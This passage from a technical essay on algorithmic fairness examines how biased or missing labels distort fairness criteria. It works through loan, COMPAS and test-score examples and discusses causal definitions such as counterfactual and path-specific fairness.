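On the records, the lender satisfied separation and failed predictive parity, and because the recorded base rates were unequal, it could not have satisfied both except in special cases. The true base rates are equal, so the theorems do not apply. The lender could have met independence, separation and predictive parity together by approving 48 repayers and 8 defaulters in B, as it did in A. By the true labels, it fails all three. The bad labels created a conflict between the criteria and hid the lender's worse treatment of repayers in B.

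The gap in predictive parity also changes direction. Approvals in B are in fact more reliable than approvals in A, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that applicants in B had to meet a higher standard. The records made B's approvals look less reliable, so a critic might have accused the lender of being too generous to B.

Repayers in B would have had less than an 80% chance of a loan even if the lender had approved more than 8 of the 20 mislabelled people. It approved only 12 recorded defaulters in B, so it can have approved at most 12 of the mislabelled people, which would have given repayers a 73.3% chance. Defaulters would have had equal chances in both groups if the lender had approved 4 of the mislabelled people, and approvals would have been about equally reliable if it had approved 6, so no single number would equalize all three measures across the groups.

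The mislabelled people don't look like a random sample of B's repayers. If they were, the lender would have approved about 16 of the 20, but it can't have approved more than 12. We therefore can't assume that the recorded approval rate for repayers is the true one.

### How much error would overturn a finding?

In a real dispute, nobody knows how many labels are wrong. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova instead asked how many would have to be wrong to overturn a conclusion. They applied this analysis to COMPAS. Its critics and defenders both used new arrests as the label, although the courts presumably care about new crimes.

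Arrest data can misrepresent who commits crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, while police arrested black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in the racial gap in arrests. Arrest may therefore be a reasonable label for violent crime but a badly biased one for drug offences.

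For simplicity, the analysis assumed that nobody was arrested for a crime they did not commit, and that arrests captured all reoffending by black defendants. Some white defendants, however, might be "hidden recidivists" who reoffended without being caught. If these made up 12% of white defendants, the true reoffending rates of black and white defendants would be equal.

The racial gap in COMPAS's error rates would persist in that case, even though the tool's defenders attributed it to unequal base rates. Putting ProPublica's figures into the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues gives a white false positive rate of at most 29%, compared with 45% for black defendants, and a white false negative rate of at least 37%, compared with 28%. Both gaps would remain no matter which defendants were the hidden reoffenders, and in most scenarios they would grow. The gap in false negatives would shrink only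 if COMPAS had identified hidden reoffenders more successfully than the ones police caught, which seems unlikely.

Although both sides relied on arrest data, the defence depended on it more heavily. If the recorded difference in base rates comes mostly from policing, the impossibility theorems no longer excuse the unequal error rates.

The finding that COMPAS was calibrated, in the weaker sense of sufficiency, is also fragile. COMPAS could fail a standard statistical test if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and at about 7% it would fail however they were distributed across the scores. On another test, 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough for it to fail if they all had a score of 8. That is a worst case, because score 8 already had the largest racial gap, but the arrest data alone cannot rule it out. Failing a significance test does not mean that the miscalibration is large.

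Label error can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. About 1,000 hidden reoffenders among 31,607 white offenders would make it calibrated. Police would need to have missed only 6.9% of the white offenders who truly reoffended. (One passage of the paper describes the original error as an underestimate, but adding hidden white reoffenders could only correct an overestimate.)

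Fawkes and colleagues turned this approach into software that calculates the best and worst possible values of a fairness measure for a given amount of error. In one test on US income data, they allowed 5% of labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing. In the worst case, a model trained to have equal error rates could then have had the largest possible gap in those rates. Across the 14 datasets, independence was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the most fragile.

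Errors in the repayment labels don't affect independence, because calculating approval rates doesn't require knowing who repaid. In the loan table, the rates are 56% and 44% whether we use the true outcomes or the recorded ones. This makes independence easier to check when labels are bad, but it isn't a reason to think that equal approval rates are fair.

Label errors also affect models trained on them. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), underrepresenting a disadvantaged group in the training data had no clear effect on fairness if the group's labels were correct, but flipping even a small share of those labels could widen the gap in true positive rates. With relatively weak label bias, leaving the group out of the training data entirely was sometimes better for its members. Label bias did the most harm when other features were strong proxies for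 group membership, because the model could then learn the false pattern for one group without applying it to the other. Collecting more data about an underrepresented group may therefore increase unfairness if the new labels come from the same biased source.

### Missing outcomes and guessed groups

Unlike the loan table, a real lender's files would show only that 48 of its 56 borrowers in A and 32 of its 44 borrowers in B repaid. These figures are enough to check predictive parity, which concerns only approved applicants, but not separation, because the lender doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor relying on these files may favour predictive parity only because they can measure it.

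Testing a new model only on past borrowers can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose the model approves 75% of past borrowers who repaid in each group, 36 of 48 in A and 24 of 32 in B. Among applicants whom the lender refused but who would have repaid, it approves 9 of 12 in A but only 2 of 8 in B. The test therefore shows equal approval rates, but among all applicants who would repay, the rates are 75% in A and 65% in B.

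Even complete data on applicants may be too narrow. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm that few women apply to because it has discriminated against women in the past. If the women who do apply fare as well as the men, auditors who look only at applicants will find nothing wrong. The researchers argue that analysts have to choose the population they care about and defend the choice, because no population is right for every purpose.

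Sometimes the auditor doesn't know each person's group and has to guess it, for instance from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that such guesses systematically shrink the disparities an audit reports, even when most of the guesses are right. If an auditor of the original lender assigned a random 10% of each group to the other group, the measured approval rates would be 54.8% and 45.2%. The gap would fall from 12 percentage points to 9.6 without any change in the lender's behaviour.

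### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A label can be correct in every case and still mislead when it stands in for something else. The best-known example is the algorithm examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019). US hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care, and it predicted each patient's cost of care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money was spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

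Suppose the same illness costs $10,000 a year to treat in group A but $8,000 in group B, because people in B get less care, and that costs rise in proportion to illness. If a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, patients in B must be 25% sicker than patients in A to qualify. The hospital's predictions can be perfectly calibrated for cost in both groups and still violate sufficiency for illness. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same score satisfies sufficiency because one checks it against cost and the other against illness.

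The hospital's cost records are accurate, so checking them would not reveal that the hospital should be predicting something other than cost. Whether arrests are a biased label or a label for the wrong thing depends on what a court wants to predict. They are accurate labels for arrests, but potentially biased labels for crime. In the terms of Friedler and colleagues, we have to name the construct before we can say how far the data distort it.

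### Equally accurate tests can still cause a conflict

The faults described so far involve differences in how the data represent the groups, but a conflict can arise even when a test works equally well for everyone.

Suppose applicants have an average true score of 60 in group A and 50 in group B. A test adds random luck to each person's true score, and luck varies by the same amount in both groups. Its reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects true differences between people, and here it is 0.8. For someone with an observed score S in a group with mean μ, the expected true score is

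$$E[T \mid S] = \mu + \rho\,(S - \mu).$$

An applicant in A who scores 60 has an expected true score of 60. For an applicant in B with the same score, it is 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58. High scores are rarer in B, so good luck is likely to account for more of any high score there.

If the college treats the two applicants alike, it will on average overestimate the one from B by two points. If it instead replaces every score with the expected true score, an applicant in A with a true score of 60 will get 60 on average, while an equally able applicant in B will get 58. So the college must either give equally able applicants different scores on average or let the same score imply different average ability in A and B.

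Psychologists who study tests have names for these two requirements. A test has **measurement invariance** if people with equal ability have the same distribution of scores in every group, which is separation with ability as the outcome. It has **prediction invariance** if people with equal scores have the same expected later result, such as college grades, in every group, which is a form of sufficiency. Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that, in a standard model of testing, a test cannot have both when groups differ in ability, except in unusual cases.

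The size of this discrepancy depends on the test's reliability. In the example, it is (1 − ρ) times the 10-point difference between the groups, so raising the reliability, ρ, to 0.95 would reduce it from two points to half a point. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, found that the discrepancy stayed below 0.2 standard deviations, which is often treated as negligible, when the groups had equal reliabilities of at least 0.7 and averages no more than half a standard deviation apart. In a real comparison of people with more and less education on a resilience questionnaire, the discrepancy was notable only for scores of 12 or below out of 40.

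Small discrepancies in scores can still produce large differences in errors once someone sets a cut-off. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) gives an example in which every applicant is suitable for a job. Applicants with an ability of 1 have a 16% chance of failing the test through bad luck, and those with an ability of 2 have a 2% chance, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of the weaker group has an ability of 1 and 80% of the stronger group has an ability of 2, the test wrongly rejects 13% of the first group and 5% of the second, because more people in the weaker group are close to the cut-off.

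Borsboom and colleagues prove that if the measured trait follows bell curves of the same width in two groups, a test with measurement invariance will accept a larger share of the suitable people in the group with the higher average, and a larger share of its acceptances there will be correct. In the other group, it will reject a larger share of the unsuitable people, and a larger share of its rejections will be correct. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects two inequalities that the original paper had backwards for groups with unequal spreads, and extends the results well beyond bell curves.

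COMPAS fits this pattern in all four respects. Black defendants had the higher rearrest rate. Among them, the tool gave higher-risk scores to a larger share of those who reoffended (72% against 52% for white defendants), and those scores were right slightly more often (63% against 59%). Among white defendants, it gave low-risk scores to a larger share of those who did not reoffend (77% against 55%), and those scores were right more often (71% against 65%). Either a biased tool or one that measured everybody's risk equally well could produce these numbers, so the pattern alone can't settle whether COMPAS was biased.

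### The older debate about tests

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the argument over which requirement matters to the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when critics asked whether school and employment tests were discriminatory. In 1968, Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for one group. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they got.

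Some people took this to show that the test favoured black students, but there are at least two other explanations. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the grades may have been more biased than the test, which would mean the labels were biased against black students. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that noise may be part of the cause, since even an unbiased test, if it is imprecise, overpredicts for the group with the lower average, as with the expected scores of 60 and 58.

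Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that earlier discussions had assumed a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure of success. His own criterion, that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed, is just as vulnerable to bad labels. In the lender's records, group B gets 110 loans for every 100 repayers and group A gets 93, but with the true labels B gets only 73 for every 100.

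In the same year, Richard Darlington expressed each of the rival criteria as the correlation it allows between test scores and group. Suppose the correlation between group and success is 0.2, and the correlation between test scores and success is 0.5. Cleary's criterion then allows a correlation of 0.4 between scores and group, Thorndike's allows 0.2, a criterion close to separation allows 0.1, and independence allows 0. If the test predicted success perfectly, the first three would all allow 0.2. Better measurement therefore brings those three closer together, but independence still conflicts with them as long as the groups really differ in success.

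Borsboom and colleagues prefer to define an unbiased test by measurement invariance. They point out that adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group could make an unbiased test satisfy prediction invariance. A prediction also depends on which later result one chooses and when one measures it. But they don't think measurement invariance is enough to make selection fair, because a fair procedure should also work equally well for each group.

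Sočan takes the position of a psychologist who has to compare two people. The psychologist knows their scores but not their abilities, so it is more natural to ask what equal scores imply. Gelman saw the same difference in perspective between a judge and a defendant. More accurate data would make the difference matter less in practice, but neither perspective depends on a mistake about the data.

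### Does fairness reduce accuracy?

Many researchers treat fairness and accuracy as competing aims, and biased test labels can exaggerate the conflict. Suppose the lender with the mislabelled records wants to approve 12 more people in B, to match the 56 approvals in A. Its decisions about B are 80% accurate according to the records, but their true accuracy is 76%. If the 12 extra people are all repayers whom the branch wrongly recorded as defaulters, approving them will lower accuracy on the records to 68% but raise true accuracy to 88%.

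This requires the lender to find the right 12 people. If it picks them at random from those it refused, accuracy will fall by about 9 percentage points when measured against the recorded labels and 3 points when measured against the true outcomes. In this case, the biased labels make the loss of accuracy from equal approval rates look larger than it is, but some of the loss is real.

Experiments show the same reversal. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), Wick and colleagues (2019) trained models on biased data, tested them on data with simulated fair labels, and found that fairer models were also more accurate. *ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar result for a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Methods trained on the biased labels lost accuracy on those labels as they became fairer, but gained accuracy on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best apparent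 trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who relied on the usual test against biased labels would have picked the wrong method. The *ABCFair* result is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it comes from one dataset.

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), Dutta and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that there are always ideal data on which fairness and accuracy agree. But those data may not describe the actual applicants.

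If fairness means independence, whether it really conflicts with accuracy depends on the true base rates. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* summarises Menon and Williamson's finding that a model can be perfectly fair and as accurate as possible only if group membership is unrelated to the outcome. So when the true base rates differ, independence reduces accuracy even if the labels are flawless, whereas separation reduces it only if prediction is imperfect. We therefore can't judge whether fairness reduces accuracy, or by how much, without knowing which criterion is used and how the labels arose.

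### What can correcting the data settle?

Correcting labels requires information about the truth that the labels don't contain. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) presents a method that gives some cases more weight in training than others. It assumes that an unbiased label exists for everyone, and that whoever recorded the labels was trying to be accurate but may have been biased. If the bias took some other form, the correction may be wrong. *How to be fair?* tested another weighting method and found that it dealt with selection bias but not with label bias. Giving more weight to a repayer whom the branch recorded as a defaulter doesn't correct the label.

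Researchers have also tried to detect bad labels without knowing the correct ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests this on models that outline objects in images. Its method looks for groups in which a model's predictions often disagree with the human annotations. The method found artificial errors and an elevated error rate in a real clinical dataset. It was less sensitive when the model had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes, because the predictions then agreed with the wrong labels. This limits its use for fairness, since the most relevant errors are often systematic.

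Test designers have a similar problem. Since the late 1970s they have looked for biased questions by comparing people of equal ability from different groups, but they usually measure ability by the score on the whole test. They can find a question that is unusually hard for one group, but if every question is biased to the same degree, none will stand out.

Suppose the lender overcomes these problems and learns exactly who repaid. If the true base rates are equal, people who favoured different criteria may no longer disagree. If the rates differ, the theorems still apply and the lender still has to choose between the criteria.

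Correct labels also don't show why people defaulted. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a lender sets the interest rate as well as deciding who gets a loan. If it charges borrowers in B more, some who could have repaid on A's terms will default, and the data will record those defaults accurately. Measuring how much of the difference in base rates the lender caused would require knowing whether the same borrowers would have defaulted at the lower rate.

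## Can a causal account of the data reconcile the criteria?

Neither accurate labels nor the group criteria can show whether the lender's own interest rate caused some of the defaults in B. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that group criteria give the same result whether group membership influences an outcome or is only correlated with it. Several researchers have therefore examined causes, hoping to show which criterion suits which situation, or that the criteria do not really conflict.

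### Counterfactual fairness

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. A causal pathway is a chain of arrows, such as the one from group to interest rate to default.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used such diagrams, with an equation for each variable, to define fairness for a single person. A decision is fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of another group, after everything that group membership affects has changed too. For a person with features x in group g, and any other group g′,

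$$P(D_{G\leftarrow g}=1 \mid X=x, G=g) = P(D_{G\leftarrow g'}=1 \mid X=x, G=g),$$

where D with the subscript G←g′ is the decision that the person would have received in group g′.

One of their examples is an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of group B like red cars more than members of A do, for reasons that have nothing to do with driving. Suppose a driver's taste for red is X = U + 3G, where U is aggressiveness and G is 1 for B and 0 for A. To find out how the insurer would have treated a driver from B with X = 5 as a member of A, we make three calculations:

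1. Infer the hidden background from the evidence: U = 5 − 3 = 2.
2. Change the group: G = 0.
3. Work out the features again: X = 2.

An insurer that charges by taste for red would use a value of 5 for this driver in one group and 2 in the other, which is unfair even though the insurer never looks at anyone's group. An insurer that charges by X − 3G would use 2 in both cases, which is fair, but it has to know the driver's group. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership doesn't affect.

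They also thought their definition made the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates irrelevant. If group and repayment are correlated and nothing else causes both, then group membership must affect repayment. In their view, a lender should then predict only the part of repayment that group membership doesn't affect. That part has the same distribution in both groups, so the base rates are equal and the theorems don't apply.

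This removes the conflict by changing the target, much as a college does when it stipulates that "we're all equal". In the original loan example, 60% of A and 40% of B would still repay, and a lender that checked its decisions against actual repayments would face the same choice as before. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) raises this difficulty about a definition Silva helped to write. A business owner who faces prejudice from customers is more likely to default, and may not benefit from a loan that ignores the risk. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of failure. That might make the loan worth giving, but the lender would still need to know the actual risk.

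### One rule, three kinds of bad data

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) find that the group criterion a counterfactually fair decision satisfies depends on how the data arose.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 with a good credit history and 50 with a poor one. In both groups, 80% of people with a good history would repay, and 20% of people with a poor one. The lender approves everyone with a good history. Group membership affects neither history nor repayment, so the rule is counterfactually fair. It would also satisfy independence, separation and predictive parity if both groups' records were complete and accurate, but only A's are. The table shows what an auditor would find under each of three faults in B's records.

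| | Approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| B, with half the repayers recorded as defaulters | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| B, with half the repayers missing | 40% | 80% | 20% | 67% |
| B, with half the people with good histories missing | 33% | 67% | 11% | 80% |

When the labels are wrong, which Anthis and Veitch call measurement error, only independence holds. Approval depends on credit history, which is unrelated to group, so both groups have the same approval rate. Recorded repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups, but recorded defaulters are twice as likely to be approved in B, so separation fails. Predictive parity fails too, because approved applicants in B appear in the records to repay only half as often. Their example is a version of COMPAS in which race affects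 whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime but not whether anyone commits it. If that were true, the tool should give higher-risk scores to equal shares of each race, and neither ProPublica's criterion nor Northpointe's would be the right test. The survey evidence on policing makes this assumption plausible for drug offences but much less so for violent crime.

Separation holds when a person's presence in the data depends on their group and their outcome ("selection on label"). For example, laboratory records might over-represent people who have a disease and people who are well off. Losing half of B's repayers from the data at random doesn't change the share of B's repayers with good histories.

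Sufficiency is the criterion that holds when presence in the data depends on group and features ("selection on predictors"). For example, a bank's customers might have chosen it partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. If the bank loses half of the people with good financial histories, the other half still repay at the same rate.

Anthis and Veitch derive these matches from a general rule about paths in the diagram. Two variables are correlated if an open path joins them. A path is closed if two of its arrows meet at a common effect, but looking only at people with a certain value of that effect opens it. When repayers are missing from the data, group and repayment both affect who is included, so they become correlated among the people who remain. The only open path from group to credit history runs through repayment, and comparing people with the same repayment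 outcome, as separation does, closes it.

The matches hold only under three conditions. First, group membership and the outcome must not affect each other, so that any correlation between them is "purely spurious". This excludes the lender whose interest rates caused defaults in B. Second, nothing else may cause both group membership and the features or outcomes. Third, no effects may cancel exactly, a condition called faithfulness. Without it, a lender could satisfy independence by approving only people with good histories in A and only people with poor histories in B. It would approve 50% of each group, but every applicant would have got the opposite decision in the other group.

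Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers obtain counterfactual fairness by identifying the matching criterion and enforcing it with existing tools. This approach may violate faithfulness, because a tool that adjusts a model until approval rates are equal may do so by making effects cancel. Silva compares building such a predictor to creating an unfaithful distribution.

Anthis and Veitch introduced each fault in turn into US income data with a simulated group, and trained a counterfactually fair model each time. The gap on the criterion matching the fault was at most 0.4 percentage points, while the gaps on the other two criteria ranged from 8 to 82 points. With wrong labels, the fair model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the faulty data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the original data (82.0% against 80.3%).

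For people who agree that group membership doesn't affect the outcome, this is good evidence that a conflict between criteria can come from a hidden assumption. They can investigate how the records came about and choose a criterion accordingly. But real records may have several faults at once. If half of B's applicants with good histories are missing and the lender also records half of the remaining repayers as defaulters, the same fair rule fails all three criteria.

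Anthis and Veitch build on earlier work, including Makar and D'Amour's *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*. That paper gives a reason to prefer separation when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes what a doctor sees on a scan.

### Is counterfactual fairness just independence?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal definition adds almost nothing to independence, and they offer a proof in each direction.

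They say a counterfactually fair decision depends only on background traits that are unrelated to group. Those traits have the same distribution in every group, so the decisions do too. This is correct for complete data if nothing else links group to the background traits. It fails when people are missing from the data. In the table, half of B's repayers are absent, and the counterfactually fair lender approves 50% of A and 40% of B.

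For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies independence and treat its output as an estimate of the person's background traits. A new predictor that repeats this estimate is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's group doesn't change their estimated traits. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly they can build a causal model of their choice.

Silva objects that a quantity doesn't become a real trait just because someone puts it in that place in a model. His counterexample can be adapted to the college whose applicants average 1100 in group A and 1000 in group B, with a standard deviation of 200 in each. Suppose the college ranks people by how far they are above their own group's average. This ranking satisfies independence. An applicant from B with a score of 1200 is one standard deviation above B's average, and the ranking is counterfactually fair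 only if that applicant would also have been one standard deviation above A's average as a member of A.

That depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores the same person would get in the two groups. If ρ is 1, the applicant would have scored 1300 in A and kept the same rank. If ρ is 0.5, the expected score in A is 1200, only half a standard deviation above average. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so the scores are compatible with either value. The college in the earlier example assumed that ρ is 1 when it treated everyone in B as having lost exactly 100 points.

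Silva is right that independence doesn't imply counterfactual fairness, so equal approval rates don't show that a decision is counterfactually fair. But as Rosenblatt and Witter point out, their result still gives auditors a simple test. If the data are complete and nothing else links group to people's background traits, unequal approval rates show that the decision is not counterfactually fair.

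More generally, Kusner and colleagues had already warned that counterfactual assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. Silva recommends more work on calculating the range of answers that the evidence allows. *CAFP* (2026) also says that the necessary causal knowledge is often unavailable or unverifiable, and it approximates counterfactual fairness by averaging predictions.

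Anthis and Veitch use an average of this kind. They predict once with the group set to A and once with it set to B, then weight each prediction by the size of its group. They prove that this works if the correlation between group and outcome is purely spurious in their sense. It doesn't work for the insurer, because the taste for red depends on both aggressiveness and group. If the groups are the same size, averaging X and X − 3 gives X − 1.5. The driver from B would then score 3.5, but the same driver would have scored 0.5 in A.

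### When only a lottery is fair

The value of ρ also determines which admissions policies are possible. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score, where race affects the score through schooling. The paper proves that such a college, to be counterfactually fair, must usually give every applicant the same chance of admission.

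The argument starts with the applicants who have the best chance, say 90%. Counterfactual fairness requires that they would also have a 90% chance, on average, had they belonged to the other group. They could have had any score there, and no score carries a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if every score in the other group carries exactly that chance. The same argument, starting from the other group, shows that everyone in the first group must also have a 90% chance.

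The argument fails if race shifts everybody's score by the same amount. If being in B lowers each person's score by exactly 100 points, the college can use cut-offs of 1300 for A and 1200 for B. But if ρ is 0.99, each applicant could have had any score in the other group, however unlikely, and only a lottery is exactly fair. A college that accepted approximate fairness could keep its cut-offs, and most applicants would get the same decision in either group, although people near the cut-offs might not.

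Adding information doesn't necessarily help. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also simulated 100,000 applicants and looked for the best policy under each of several causal definitions. In every case, some other policy produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. The policies they found were therefore Pareto dominated, meaning that anyone who wanted more of both would choose the alternative. They prove that most of the definitions lead to dominated policies for almost every possible distribution of applicants.

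This is a serious objection for a college that adopted a causal criterion to help disadvantaged applicants. It has less force against someone who thinks race should not influence admissions, regardless of the results. The objection is also not unique to causal criteria, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove an analogous result for ordinary separation.

### Ruling on each pathway

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of group membership on a decision, but a college might want to permit some. It could accept that race affects admissions through applicants' preparation, while rejecting any effect through access to test coaching. Definitions that allow this distinction are called path-specific.

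Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use pathways to connect independence with sufficiency, which they call predictive parity. They divide the gap between groups into three effects:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=B) - P(D=1 \mid G=A) = DE - IE - SE.$$

DE is the direct effect of group membership, and IE is its indirect effect through variables it influences, such as prior convictions. SE is the "spurious" effect of variables correlated with group membership but not caused by it, such as age. The indirect and spurious effects have minus signs because Plecko and Bareinboim measure them in the opposite direction, from B to A.

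Someone must then decide whether each effect is a "business necessity", a legal term for a disparity that the needs of the task can justify. The algorithm applies one of two tests to each effect:

- If the effect is forbidden, it must be zero in the predictions.
- If the effect is permitted, it must be the same size in the predictions as in the actual outcomes.

Forbidding all three leads to independence, and permitting all three leads towards sufficiency. Sufficiency requires a prediction to pass on the real effect. Suppose that being in B lowers everyone's college grade by 10 points, and that applicants from both groups have an accurate predicted grade of 60. Those from B would have averaged 70 as members of A, so their greater ability makes up for the 10 points they lose, and both sets of students average 60. If the college predicted grades from ability alone, students from B with a prediction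 of 60 would average 50 while those from A would still average 60, so sufficiency would fail.

Plecko and Bareinboim prove a general version of this cancellation for diagrams without spurious effects. The gap in outcomes between people with the same prediction is the sum of a causal term and a selection term, and the designer can change only the selection term. Sufficiency requires the two terms to add up to zero.

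Permitting all three effects does not quite guarantee sufficiency, though. If all three match, the algorithm ensures only that the gap in predictions equals the gap in base rates, along with whatever the effects show separately. In a diagram with only an arrow from group to repayment, this condition is base rate tracking, which a lender can satisfy even after swapping applicants' scores within a group.

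Plecko and Bareinboim apply the algorithm to COMPAS, comparing white and non-white defendants. They imagine a court that permits differences due to age and sex but forbids direct effects of race and effects through criminal record and current charge. They adjust the data to produce predictions that comply. The table gives each pathway's contribution in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the sum. Positive numbers mean higher risk for non-white defendants.

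| | Direct | Through record and charge | Through age and sex | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reoffending, as recorded | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 8.15 |
| COMPAS predictions | 6 ± 2.96 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 17.48 |
| Adjusted predictions | −0.72 ± 1.11 | 0.25 ± 1.98 | 2.75 ± 1.22 | 2.28 |

COMPAS fails on the two forbidden pathways and passes on age and sex. It would fail on the direct pathway whether the court forbade or permitted that pathway, because a forbidden effect must be zero and a permitted one must match the effect in the outcomes, which is also about zero.

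The size of the direct effect depends on which variables the causal diagram includes. Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that the direct effect violates the legal ban on disparate treatment, meaning different treatment because of race. But COMPAS never receives a defendant's race. It uses answers about employment and housing, which their diagram leaves out, so the "direct" effect includes any influence of race through those answers. If the diagram included them, some of the 6 points might count as part of the indirect effect, which a court could judge differently.

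The adjusted predictions came closer to independence than COMPAS did, but they were less well calibrated. Plecko and Bareinboim then tried four different rulings. The ruling that permitted nothing violated independence least and sufficiency most. The ruling that permitted age, sex, record and charge did the reverse, but it still forbade the direct effect, so the experiment didn't test a fully permissive ruling.

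The theorem still holds, since no ruling on pathways satisfies both independence and sufficiency when base rates differ. But the analysis lets us break the choice between these two criteria into several smaller choices. It doesn't include separation, so we can't use it to determine which ruling would justify ProPublica's complaint about unequal error rates.

### Comparing matched applicants

In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) argues that comparing similar members of each group removes the conflict between separation and predictive parity. This technique is called matching, and researchers often use it when they can't run an experiment.

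Suppose 75 of the 100 applicants in A have good credit histories, compared with 25 of the 100 in B. As before, 80% of people with good histories repay, as do 20% of people with poor ones, and the lender approves everyone with a good history. Predictive parity holds because 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups, but the lender approves 92% of repayers in A and only 57% in B. If we pair each applicant in B with one in A who has the same history, and drop those left unpaired, each group has 25 applicants with good histories and 25 with poor ones. The base rates are then equal, the lender approves 80% of repayers in both groups, and predictive parity still holds.

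The matched comparison shows that the lender treated people with the same history alike, and that the unequal error rates came from the different mix of histories. But if people in B with good histories repaid less often than people in A with good histories, the base rates would still differ after matching and the conflict would return. Choosing what to match on also requires the same judgement as deciding whether a causal pathway is fair. Someone who thinks discrimination gave B its poorer credit histories will object that matching on history hides the unfairness.

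In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on the COMPAS data. They added the racial gaps in true and false positive rates and subtracted the gap in predictive value. By their account of Beigang's theory, the result should be zero for perfectly matched groups. It was 0.37 in the full data and 0.11 in a sample of 1,000 pairs matched on sex, age, prior convictions and charge. Other matched samples gave results between 0.13 and 0.22, each lower than in the corresponding unmatched data.

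Matching therefore reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. The remaining conflict could reflect unfair treatment, or differences that the researchers had no data on. The matched sample also repeated some records up to seven times, and 51% of its defendants had no prior convictions, compared with 29% in the full data. Some of the reduction may therefore come from studying a different mix of defendants.

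Beigang doesn't think counterfactual fairness resolves the conflict. He proves that, under certain conditions, it is incompatible with both separation and predictive parity. He proposes a weaker version, causal relevance fairness, which he considers closer to philosophical theories of discrimination.

### Can race be a cause?

Counterfactual definitions assume that we can imagine someone belonging to another group while remaining the same person. Anthis and Veitch describe a hypothetical black defendant called Bob and ask what it would mean for him to be white. He might have been born to white parents, or his parents might have been born to white parents. He might have grown up in the same majority-black neighbourhood or somewhere else. If his neighbourhood would have been the same, it isn't an effect of his race, and a court's counterfactually fair tool can take it into account, but if his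 family would have lived elsewhere, the tool has to correct for it.

Nilforoshan and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) on the need to specify what changing a person's race means. On a more radical view, no suitable specification exists. If living under segregation and being a target of certain kinds of policing are part of what it is to be black in the United States, they are not separate variables that race causes, and a causal diagram that treats them as such misdescribes race even before any effect is estimated.

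One response is to study perceived race instead. Researchers can change the name on a job application and see whether employers respond differently. The experiment is clear, but it measures only how the employer reacts to the application, not the effect of race on the applicant's schooling. It would also detect no effect in a tool that never receives the name.

Silva rejects the objection, arguing that the difficulty of defining an intervention on every aspect of race doesn't rule out that some aspects can be causes. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects all causal claims about race. But users of a counterfactual criterion must still specify which aspects would change, and those who choose different aspects can reach different verdicts on the same decision.

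### Who decides which pathways are fair?

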